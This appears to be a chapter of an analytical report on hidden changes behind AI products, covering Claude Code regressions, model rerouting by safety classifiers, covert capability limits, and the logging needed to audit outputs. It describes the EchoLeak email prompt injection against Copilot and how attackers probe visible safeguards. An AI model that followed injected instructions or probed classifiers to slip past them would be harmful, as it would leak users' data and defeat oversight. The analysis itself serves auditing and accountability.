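Some users partly diagnosed the problem themselves. By 12 March, Chaban had traced a week of shallow plans and missed edge cases to the effort setting (*Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Chaban could do this because Anthropic had announced the change.

Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD audited 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, from work on a compiler between January and March. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, starting in mid-February.

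Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a display setting had probably distorted the analysis, because it kept the model's reasoning out of the transcripts on users' machines even though the model was still reasoning. That is a fair objection to counts of reasoning text, but it doesn't explain a fall in file reads. The post-mortem doesn't explain the mid-February start either, since the first of the three changes came later. One possible cause, mentioned in Cherny's reply, is that on 9 February Anthropic changed the default for Opus 4.6 to a new mode in which the model decides how long to think. However, the audit covers only one team's work on one project, and the tasks may also have changed.

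On 1 April, while the reasoning bug was active, Anthropic stopped producing summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions. This made transcripts less useful for identifying sessions affected by the bug, because reasoning was missing from the transcripts of unaffected sessions too.

Anthropic made repairs before it fully explained them to the public. When Axios asked about the complaints in mid-April, the company had already fixed the reasoning bug, but it pointed to a 6 March post by Cherny about the effort setting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that executives at first stressed that the changelog covered the changes. Anthropic gave its full explanation 50 days after the first change.

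### Why internal tests missed the problems

Anthropic's tests had shown that the change to the effort setting caused a small loss of capability, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore isn't quite right to count all three changes as failures of internal testing.

The reasoning bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, which a short automated test would not normally include. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. When engineers tried the public build, an unrelated change to how the product displays reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models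 review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the system prompt's line about length. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length line.

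A drop of that size is easy to miss. On a hypothetical test of 500 coding tasks, three percentage points is 15 tasks, and two runs with an identical prompt can differ by nearly that much by chance. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the drop, but this result was picked out from several evaluations. The figure also covers only the effect of one line on one test, not the whole decline. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in code quality across a team's ordinary work, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks.

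Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised to release changes gradually if they might reduce quality, improve its tools for reviewing prompt edits, and have more staff use the public build. It said it would explain product decisions on X and GitHub, but it did not promise to publish Claude Code's prompt or list every edit in the changelog. A few months later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* described some large cuts to the prompt.

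### A broken rule and three approved changes

Someone at xAI broke a rule by editing the live prompt. The company could presumably identify the person from its records, though it never did so publicly, and a technical lock on the prompt would have stopped the edit. A lock would not have stopped the three changes at Anthropic, because the company had approved them all. Its staff had sensible reasons for each: a frozen screen, the cost of resuming old sessions, and a wordy model. An auditor looking only for unauthorised edits would have passed Claude Code throughout March and April.

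The harm from the length line was also harder to see. One reply about South Africa to a question about baseball was enough to show that Grok had gone wrong. Any single piece of bad code, however, could have been an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison over many tasks revealed the harm. xAI's review rule was worth enforcing, but a company also has to measure the effects of the edits it approves, and keep measuring them after release.

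Anthropic's eventual account was much more useful than xAI's, which gave little beyond the time of its edit. Anthropic quoted the offending line and explained the bug step by step, so other companies can check their own products for the same faults.

### What could a customer have known?

A company that built a product on the Claude Agent SDK would have been affected even though neither its own code nor the model it was paying for had changed. Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected was true, but it would not have helped this company, because its requests passed through the harness.

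The changelog was incomplete even on the effort setting. The 4 March entry listed only Max and Team subscribers. The 7 April entry recorded a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise users, people using an API key, and those who reach Claude through other cloud companies, so the lower default had evidently spread beyond the groups in the first entry.

A determined customer could have read the prompt itself. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps but not that of Claude Code. But Claude Code runs on the customer's machine, so the customer can find the text there. Zechner (2025) intercepted the requests the software sends, because its saved session files leave out the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Piebald's *claude code system prompts* extracts the text from each new version within minutes of its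 release. It lists more than 110 pieces, many of which the software includes only under certain conditions.

With these tools, a customer could have spotted the length line on the day it appeared. But the line looks harmless, and Anthropic had found nothing wrong with it in its own tests. To detect the problem, the customer would have needed to run a large set of its own tasks before and after the update. Reading the prompt would not have exposed the reasoning bug, because it was in the code that decides how much of the conversation to keep. A log of complete requests might have revealed it, but Claude Code only gained an option to record those on 16 April, six days after the repair.

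Suppose the invented integrator had built the travel insurer's claims assistant on this kit, and the bug had affected it. A customer describes the damaged suitcase, spends over an hour looking for the receipt, and returns. From then on, the assistant loses track of why it chose one policy edition over another. The integrator's tests all pass because they use short conversations. The insurer sees the same model name as before and has no reason to suspect the harness.

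The integrator could protect itself by staying on a version it had tested. Since June 2026, Anthropic has let organisations restrict their staff's copies of Claude Code to an approved range of versions. Staying on a version from before 26 March would probably have avoided both the bug and the length line. But the integrator would also have missed a 9 April security fix for a flaw that could let Claude Code run harmful commands without asking permission.

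## What happens when a different model answers?

In the Claude Code episode, the model stayed the same while the software around it changed. In other cases, a company serves a different model under the same name. These changes have different causes and leave different evidence, though users often describe them all as a secret downgrade.

Suppose the invented integrator's software always requests a model called B-Large. Developer B's servers might send some of those requests to a smaller model, B-Small. They might run B-Large with a fault or with settings the integrator didn't choose. Or Developer B might train a new model and call it B-Large too.

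| Change (invented example) | Model name in the log | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| B-Small answers instead of B-Large | B-Small, if the host reports what actually ran | The platform can reject the answer or ask again |
| B-Large runs with a fault or different settings | B-Large | Only Developer B |
| Developer B gives the name B-Large to a new model | B-Large, unless the log also has a version date | The integrator can retest, or ask for the old version if it still exists |

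### The right model on the wrong servers

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

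The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. In a hypothetical 1,000 sessions of 20 messages each, an error rate of 0.8% would send 160 of the 20,000 messages to the wrong server. If each message were misrouted independently, about 150 sessions would contain at least one bad answer, and most of those would contain only one. If whole sessions stuck to the wrong server from the first message, eight users would get only bad answers and the other 992 would see no sign of the problem.

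*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's own account, reports that a routing error affected platforms unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, so a company that bought the model through Google would have had almost no chance of noticing.

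Two more bugs appeared in late August. A configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The other bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely candidates, but it sometimes dropped the most likely one, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. An earlier workaround had hidden this problem until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

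Nobody had swapped the model in any of these cases, so a log entry reading "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been correct but useless.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, according to the post-mortem passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). The rules that protect customers' conversations therefore also hide evidence of faults in them. On 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic described two of the bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them.

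Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. When users complained about Claude Code the following spring, Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. That ruled out one kind of change early, though finding the causes still took weeks.

### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's diversions were deliberate. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

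Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it decided message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics covered more than acute distress. Users had also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" as one of the models answering.

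Many of those who complained were paying customers. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the routing off and that it wasn't very clear when a switch had happened. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

OpenAI had a serious reason for switching models without announcing it. A more careful model may serve a person in crisis better, and a notice of the switch could feel like a rebuke. But disclosure on request works poorly when the router chooses a model separately for each message. If a user asks "Which model are you?", that question is a new, unemotional message, so the default model might answer it and truthfully name itself, even though another model wrote the reply that prompted the question. Labeling each answer with the model that wrote it would avoid this problem.

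### Codex users read their logs

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous it is. OpenAI listed "routing some high-risk traffic to less capable models" among the uses for the results.

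A week later, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower in the afternoon and felt different. They turned on detailed logging, found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response, and posted the log entry on the forum Hacker News as *Ask HN* (2026). The thread also contains a complaint that the switch came back after identity verification with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

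OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice in general on the day of release, but it did not tell this user when it happened. A sentence in a system card lets a regulator or a careful buyer ask about rerouting, but a programmer deciding whether to trust the code they just received needs to be told at the time.

OpenAI said it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex, according to a company message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, users could see a reroute in both a notice and the log's model field. For businesses that call the model through the API, OpenAI planned instead to return an error with the code "cyber_policy" when suspicious traffic passed a threshold, so their software could at least detect that something had happened. A more recent OpenAI help page describes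 a message that tells some users a request needs extra checks and offers a retry with a faster, possibly less capable model, which lets the user make the choice that the router used to make.

Such monitors also flag harmless requests. On a test set of difficult cases, OpenAI's reasoning monitor had a precision of 37.1% for user prompts and 24.1% for the model's responses, so about 63 of every 100 prompts it flagged were not in the dangerous categories. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous prompts, but the monitor still missed about 22% of those in the test. The test consisted largely of borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary programming. They do show that a security engineer doing legitimate work close to the dangerous categories could expect to be switched away from the chosen model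 fairly often.

### Claude Fable 5

The most heated dispute of this kind began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model), and building the most advanced AI models, which Anthropic calls frontier LLM development.

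For most of these subjects, the diversion was visible. When a classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The diversions also affected test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, but Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of the trials, so the score reflects both models. Mythos 5, without the diversions, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Both figures can be right, because coding work in a terminal looks like hacking more often than most conversations do.

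Anthropic treated frontier AI development differently. The original wording has since gone from the system card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves it. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. It would answer them itself, less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic named three methods:

- Prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives.
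- Steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes, to push it towards or away from some behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, while leaving the rest of the model alone.

A programmer who checked the logs, as the Codex subscriber had done, would have found nothing wrong. The model field would have read "Fable 5", which was accurate in that no other model had answered.

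Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If a million requests were spread evenly over 10,000 organisations, the limits would affect 300 requests, nearly all from fewer than ten organisations. Those organisations would have sent fewer than 1,000 requests in total, so almost a third of their requests would get a deliberately weaker answer. Anthropic did not publish the real share, but it was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

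The company's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would hold back the developers most willing to break that rule.

### The objections and the reversal

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects many of the responses, which contain two different complaints.

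One objection was about secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Lambert was less critical of the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, writing on his site, Interconnects, that they were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its views. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, feared that "secret sabotage" would hurt the reputation of AI safety as a whole by supporting the theory that safety is an excuse for monopoly.

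The other complaint was about the restriction itself, hidden or not. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while restricting everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pictured Claude becoming "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the job. That probably overstated the hidden limits, since Anthropic listed narrow targets such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training and chip design. But the visible biology filter covered drug design, and Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

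By the next day, Anthropic had changed its policy. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company announced that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. On 11 June it revised the system card and noted the revision in a changelog at the front. The new version still mentions that the initial safeguards modified the model's capabilities at runtime and that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, but it no longer lists the methods. Finding out what Anthropic told its customers on launch day now requires an older copy or a quotation.

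The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop that category of refusals.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). "Visible safeguards can be probed," it wrote, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

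Someone who wants help with a forbidden task may rewrite the request repeatedly. If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, the attacker knows a version has got through when no notice appears. To make this harder, the developer broadens the classifier, which then flags more innocent requests. If the notice never appears, the attacker can't easily learn what the classifier catches, so the developer can keep it narrow. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned in its statement to Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

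In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this logic but still concludes that hidden limits are unacceptable. Even if they affect only 0.03% of requests, far more people will suspect them whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. Mowshowitz would rather have a visible switch to Opus 4.8 in 0.3% of cases, ten times as many, because the worst outcome is then an answer from a good model. Some of the angriest replies to Anthropic insisted that the true rate must have been well above 0.03%. Outsiders had no good way to check, which was central to the complaint.

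False positives are also much worse when they are hidden. A researcher who sees an unwarranted notice can rephrase, complain or use another product. Without a notice, the researcher may spend a week on bad advice, or publish a model comparison in which Fable 5 does poorly for reasons unrelated to its ability. An integrator would pass the weakened answer to its own customers as the best the model could do.

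It's also doubtful that secrecy would have worked well against its main targets. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that it was chiefly worried about foreign adversaries. A well-funded laboratory can give the same engineering problem to several models and notice that Fable 5 is strangely bad at it, and statistical tests on many answers might reveal more. Hiding the limits would still have slowed a capable attacker, who would have had to judge the quality of each answer instead of looking for a notice. But a graduate student with one subscription is unlikely to run such tests, and would have had less reason to expect the limits in the first place.

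Mowshowitz fairly counters that every developer already trains its models to hold back on some subjects, and users don't see that either. But training affects everyone who uses the model, so an outside tester has some chance of finding its effects. A limit that applies only to selected requests could leave all public benchmark results unchanged.

The predicted increase in false positives has not clearly appeared in this category either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page describing the system as of autumn 2026, lists frontier AI development among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The page gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can compare the visible safeguard's rate with the hidden one's. But the listing suggests that much of the imprecision came from haste, and that a company with more time can make a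 safeguard visible without making it very broad.

### Who sees the notice

In Anthropic's apps, the user now sees a notice when the model switches, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they decide what to do next. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

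Most products with an orchestration layer depend on an API, and Anthropic's API works differently. By default, it blocks the request and returns a reason. If a developer opts in to automatic fallback, the response records any fallback in fields that an auditor would want to keep. A blocked request still returns the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, so software that checks only for error codes could treat the response as a complete answer.

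Suppose the invented insurer's platform uses a model with safeguards like these and has opted in to fallback. A customer claims for a holiday cut short by food poisoning and attaches a hospital letter that names the toxin. The letter triggers the biology classifier, so an older model assesses the claim. Developer A properly reports the switch in the response it sends to the platform. Whether the integrator, the insurer or the customer learns of the switch depends on what the platform does with that part of the response.

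The bill might be the insurer's only sign that a different model answered, because Anthropic charges for the Opus answer separately, at Opus rates. To deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those its biology classifier stops.

### Old names and new weights

A company can also change the model behind a name for commercial reasons. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek pointed the name of its V4 Pro model at another model, V4.1 Flash. Software that requested V4 Pro would keep working unchanged, but its owner's tests of V4 Pro would no longer apply to the model in use.

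Version dates help show which model answered. The entry the Codex subscriber found, "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", identifies a particular release, whereas "GPT-5.2" could cover several. A date would not have revealed Anthropic's faulty servers or its hidden limits on Fable 5, because neither involved a new release.

Fallback rules can also use names that refer to different models over time. At launch, Anthropic described the substitute for Fable 5 as "the most recent Claude Opus model", which then meant Opus 4.8. By autumn, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5, while blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity still went to Opus 4.8. Different models could therefore answer the same blocked question about toxins in June and October, even though the user had selected Fable 5 both times.

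A new name can also hide an existing model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Further training can change a model a great deal, so Composer 2 is not just Kimi renamed. But a buyer who knew only the name Composer 2 would not have known to look up the tests that Moonshot and others had run on Kimi K2.5, or to ask which results still applied to Composer 2.

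## What must be recorded to reconstruct an output?

To reconstruct an output, an investigator needs to know what text the model received and where each piece came from, since several companies may have supplied it. The investigator also needs to know which model and settings produced the answer, and what the software did to the answer before anyone read it. A log can contain the right model name and still not be enough, as with Anthropic's faulty servers in 2025.

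### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that would reveal them. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators examine the working conditions and management decisions that led to a pilot's error.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors are features of the product that stay the same from one use to the next: the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors vary from case to case and include a vague request, a tool that is out of service, or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes with its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, make a poor choice, or carry out a good choice badly. They use "cognitive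 error" to describe observable behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks as a person does.

The six possible faults behind the invented insurer's wrong answer include all three kinds.

| Possible fault (invented example) | Kind of cause | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The search fetched last year's policy | Contextual | The passage and its edition |
| The memory note had the date of an earlier trip | Contextual | The text of the note |
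| The integrator left a sample deadline in the template | System | The system prompt as sent |
| The sub-agent quoted the limit for another type of claim | Cognitive | The passage and the sub-agent's reply |
| The model miscounted | Cognitive | The dates supplied and the model's answer |
| The formatting step cut a condition | System | The text before and after that step |

Some faults fit two categories. An outdated policy in the document store is a contextual factor, but a search with no date filter is a system factor. The insurer could fix the problem by removing the document, or the platform could add a filter. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever category points to a useful repair.

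The paper's main table lists 18 kinds of information under three headings and marks which of three kinds of cause each can help identify. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. System documentation and access includes change logs, version numbers, settings and, where necessary, access to the system itself. Tool information covers what each tool does, its version, its state and its errors. Most items help identify one kind of cause. For example, retrieved text helps identify contextual factors, and change logs help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning, its outputs and the timestamps can help identify all three kinds.

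Read row by row, the table understates what an investigator needs. It marks retrieved text as evidence of contextual factors only, but an investigator would also need to see the passage the sub-agent was given to tell whether it had misread the policy. The model's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge.

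### What goes in a report and what stays on file

Much of this information is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues would put only some of it in an incident report. The report would give the exact model and system version, links to published documentation, harmless settings such as temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), a description of the tools, and a redacted log. The developer and deployer would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the change logs, training details, and the state of each tool before and after the incident. Investigators could request these records. After a serious incident, they might also need secure access to the same model version in the same software environment.

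In the invented case, the insurer could report that its assistant had applied last year's policy, and name the model and the search tool, without revealing anything about the customer. The insurer would keep the customer's messages on file.

A change log needs an entry for every change to the live product. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for each new model version that includes any changes to the surrounding code, but two of the three changes that harmed Claude Code in spring 2026 happened between model releases.

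They work through only one case in detail: EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract a company's confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without anyone clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information was enough to show that Copilot's software had caught neither the malicious email nor the outgoing data, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences. The case is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't test the framework, because the analysis goes no further than the public evidence.

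*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the list for security incidents, with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. It adds every read from and write to an agent's memory, the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, and all messages between agents. For several items, it also recommends recording both what the design allowed and what actually happened, because the two can differ. Many Android apps, for example, request permissions that they never use. Likewise, a diagram of the claims assistant would include the sub-agent, but on a given day the first model might have answered without calling it.

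Pustozerova and colleagues present their scheme as preliminary. They leave open which items should be mandatory, how to record them efficiently, and how much activity before and after an incident to keep.

### A minimum record for one request

Neither list has a separate entry for why a router picked one model over another. The table below adds one, and other details that would have helped in the cases described earlier. An orchestration layer would need to keep these fields for every request.

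| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Rendered prompt for each model call | What did the model receive? |
| Author and version of each part of the prompt | Who wrote these words, and when did they last change? |
| Router's candidates, scores, threshold and policy version | Why did this model get the request? |
| Model requested and model that served, with version dates | Did a different model answer? |
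| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Did the same model run differently? |
| Retrieved text, with its source, edition and relevance score | Did the model have the right facts? |
| Tool calls, with their inputs, results and errors | What did the software look up or do? |
| Filters, with their scores, thresholds and actions | Did the software block or alter anything? |
| Retries and fallbacks | Was this the first attempt? |
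| Output before and after each later step | Did the reader see what the model wrote? |
| Version of the live configuration, and its approval | Who allowed this setup, and on what evidence? |

An auditor needs both the rendered prompt and a list of its parts. The invented integrator's template alone would not show which of its 32 possible versions the model received, or what the memory note contained. The rendered prompt would show both, but it is one long text in which the integrator's words, the insurer's words and a model's summary may look alike. The auditor needs the list to tell them apart.

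Storing every rendered prompt takes a lot of space, because each call in an agent's session usually repeats the conversation so far. If a session has 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts contain 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. A platform could instead store each part once and record the order in which the software joined them. An auditor would find each part's author and version in the same record. This works only if the stored parts never change. For memory and outside data, Pustozerova and colleagues would accept a version number, but they want a full copy if there is no versioning or if the agent itself can edit the text.

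Even if the platform records exactly what it sent, its copy of the prompt may be incomplete. OpenAI's rules allow a host to insert its own system messages, and the host's software converts the messages into tokens, so only the host can record exactly what reached the model.

For routers and filters, the score means little without the threshold. *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability, gives an example from medicine (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). A checker finds that a set of guidelines supports three of the four claims in a model's answer, for a score of 0.75. The software sends the answer to a person for review if the threshold is 0.85, but not if it is 0.70. The paper treats the choice of threshold as an accountability decision and calls for a written justification. A router's threshold should be treated the same way, since it determines which customers get the weaker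 model.

### The claims assistant's record

Here is how such a record might look for the customer's question about the damaged suitcase. All the entries are invented.

| Step | Record for 14 April (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Live configuration | Version 88. The integrator's product manager approved it on 9 April, after a test with 200 questions |
| Router | Candidates: A-Large and B-Large. Predicted chance that A-Large would answer better: 0.31. Threshold: 0.50. Routing policy: version 12. Choice: B-Large |
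| First model call | Requested and served: B-Large, version of 10 February. Effort: medium. Full prompt stored. Parts: integrator's template, version 41; insurer's two lines, version 3; memory note of 11 February, written by a model; customer's question |
| Trip lookup | Sent: policy number. Returned: flight home on 3 March |
| Instruction to sub-agent | "Find the time limit for damaged baggage." Author: B-Large |
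| Search | Last year's policy, section 4.2: score 0.91. Current policy, section 4.2: score 0.90. Passed on: last year's only, full text stored |
| Sub-agent's call | Same model and settings. Full prompt stored. Reply: "30 days from the flight home, or longer after a hospital stay" |
| First model's answer | "The deadline was 2 April, 30 days after your flight home. You may have longer if you were in hospital." |
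| Formatting | Delivered: "I'm sorry, the deadline for this claim has passed." |
| Filters, retries, fallbacks | None |

With this record, an auditor could rule out most of the six faults in a few minutes. The sub-agent's reply matches the passage it received. B-Large counted correctly, because 30 days after 3 March is 2 April. The stored prompt would show whether the template contained a sample deadline and whether the memory note mentioned another trip. If it shows neither, the 30 days came from the search, which returned last year's policy because that version scored 0.01 higher than the current one.

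The record also shows that the formatting step removed the deadline and the exception for hospital stays, a second fault that nobody had complained about. If that step had kept the date and the 30 days, the customer could have compared them with the policy and challenged the answer.

If the platform had kept only the delivered sentence, the model's name and the template's version, the auditor could have checked the template but none of the other five possibilities.

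The routing entry is less conclusive. The score was 0.31, so a threshold of 0.30 would have sent the question to A-Large. But A-Large might have received the same outdated passage and given the same answer.

### Traces and spans

Software companies already have a method for collecting records like these, called tracing. Tracing software records each operation as a span, with its start time, end time and details. The spans from one request share an identifier, and each points to the operation that started it, so together they form a tree called a trace. In the claims assistant's trace, the top span would cover the whole request. The spans for the router, the first model's calls, the trip lookup and the sub-agent would be beneath it. The spans for the search and the second model's call would be beneath the sub-agent's span.

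These records are easier to combine if everyone uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, provides a list of such names for generative AI in *Gen AI*. The list has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. It also covers much of the rest of the minimum record, including system instructions, messages, search queries, retrieved documents, tool inputs and results, and settings such as temperature.

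According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span name for a model call normally combines the operation and the requested model, as in "chat gpt-4". A list of span names therefore shows the model that the software requested, even if a different one responded.

Companies can follow these conventions without keeping the prompts. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, explains that recording prompts and responses is opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes tool definitions opt-in. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required software that captured prompts to let users turn this off, partly because of privacy and the size of the data. Both are fair concerns for an insurer whose customers attach hospital letters. But with prompt recording off, the claims assistant's trace could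 include several model calls, a search and the number of tokens each call used, but not the words "30 days".

Even with every field on OpenTelemetry's list filled in, some questions would remain:

- The list has no fields for the router's other candidates, its scores or its threshold.
- It has a field for a prompt's name, but none for the prompt's version, the authors of its parts or the approval behind it.
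- Each retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the edition is not among the required details. In the invented case, the identifier would help only if the two policies had different ones.
- There is a field for the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning, but none for the reasoning effort that the software requested, which was the setting behind the first of Claude Code's problems in 2026.

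The provider field is also only a best guess. Many hosts copy OpenAI's interface, so monitoring software may record "openai" when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the server's address as well.

A platform can add its own fields, though other companies' tools may not be able to interpret them. The standard may also add similar fields later. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the OpenTelemetry project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that it could revise them and number their versions independently. They were still marked "Development" in late August, with no official release. An integrator that adopts them now should record which version it used, because the field names may change.

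### A real routing record

Anthropic's API returns a fairly detailed record when a safety classifier blocks a request and another model takes over. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example in which a developer requests Claude Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The response reports the switch in three places:

- The main model field names Opus 4.8, the model that served the answer.
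- A handoff block gives the model that declined, the model that continued and the trigger, here a refusal in the category "cyber".
- A list of attempts has one entry for Fable 5, with no output tokens, and one for Opus 4.8, with 264.

An auditor can tell from this record which model the developer wanted, which one answered, roughly why they differ and how many attempts there were. The record contains no classifier score or threshold, and the category can be blank. It also doesn't identify the text that triggered the classifier, and that text may have been in a file or a search result.

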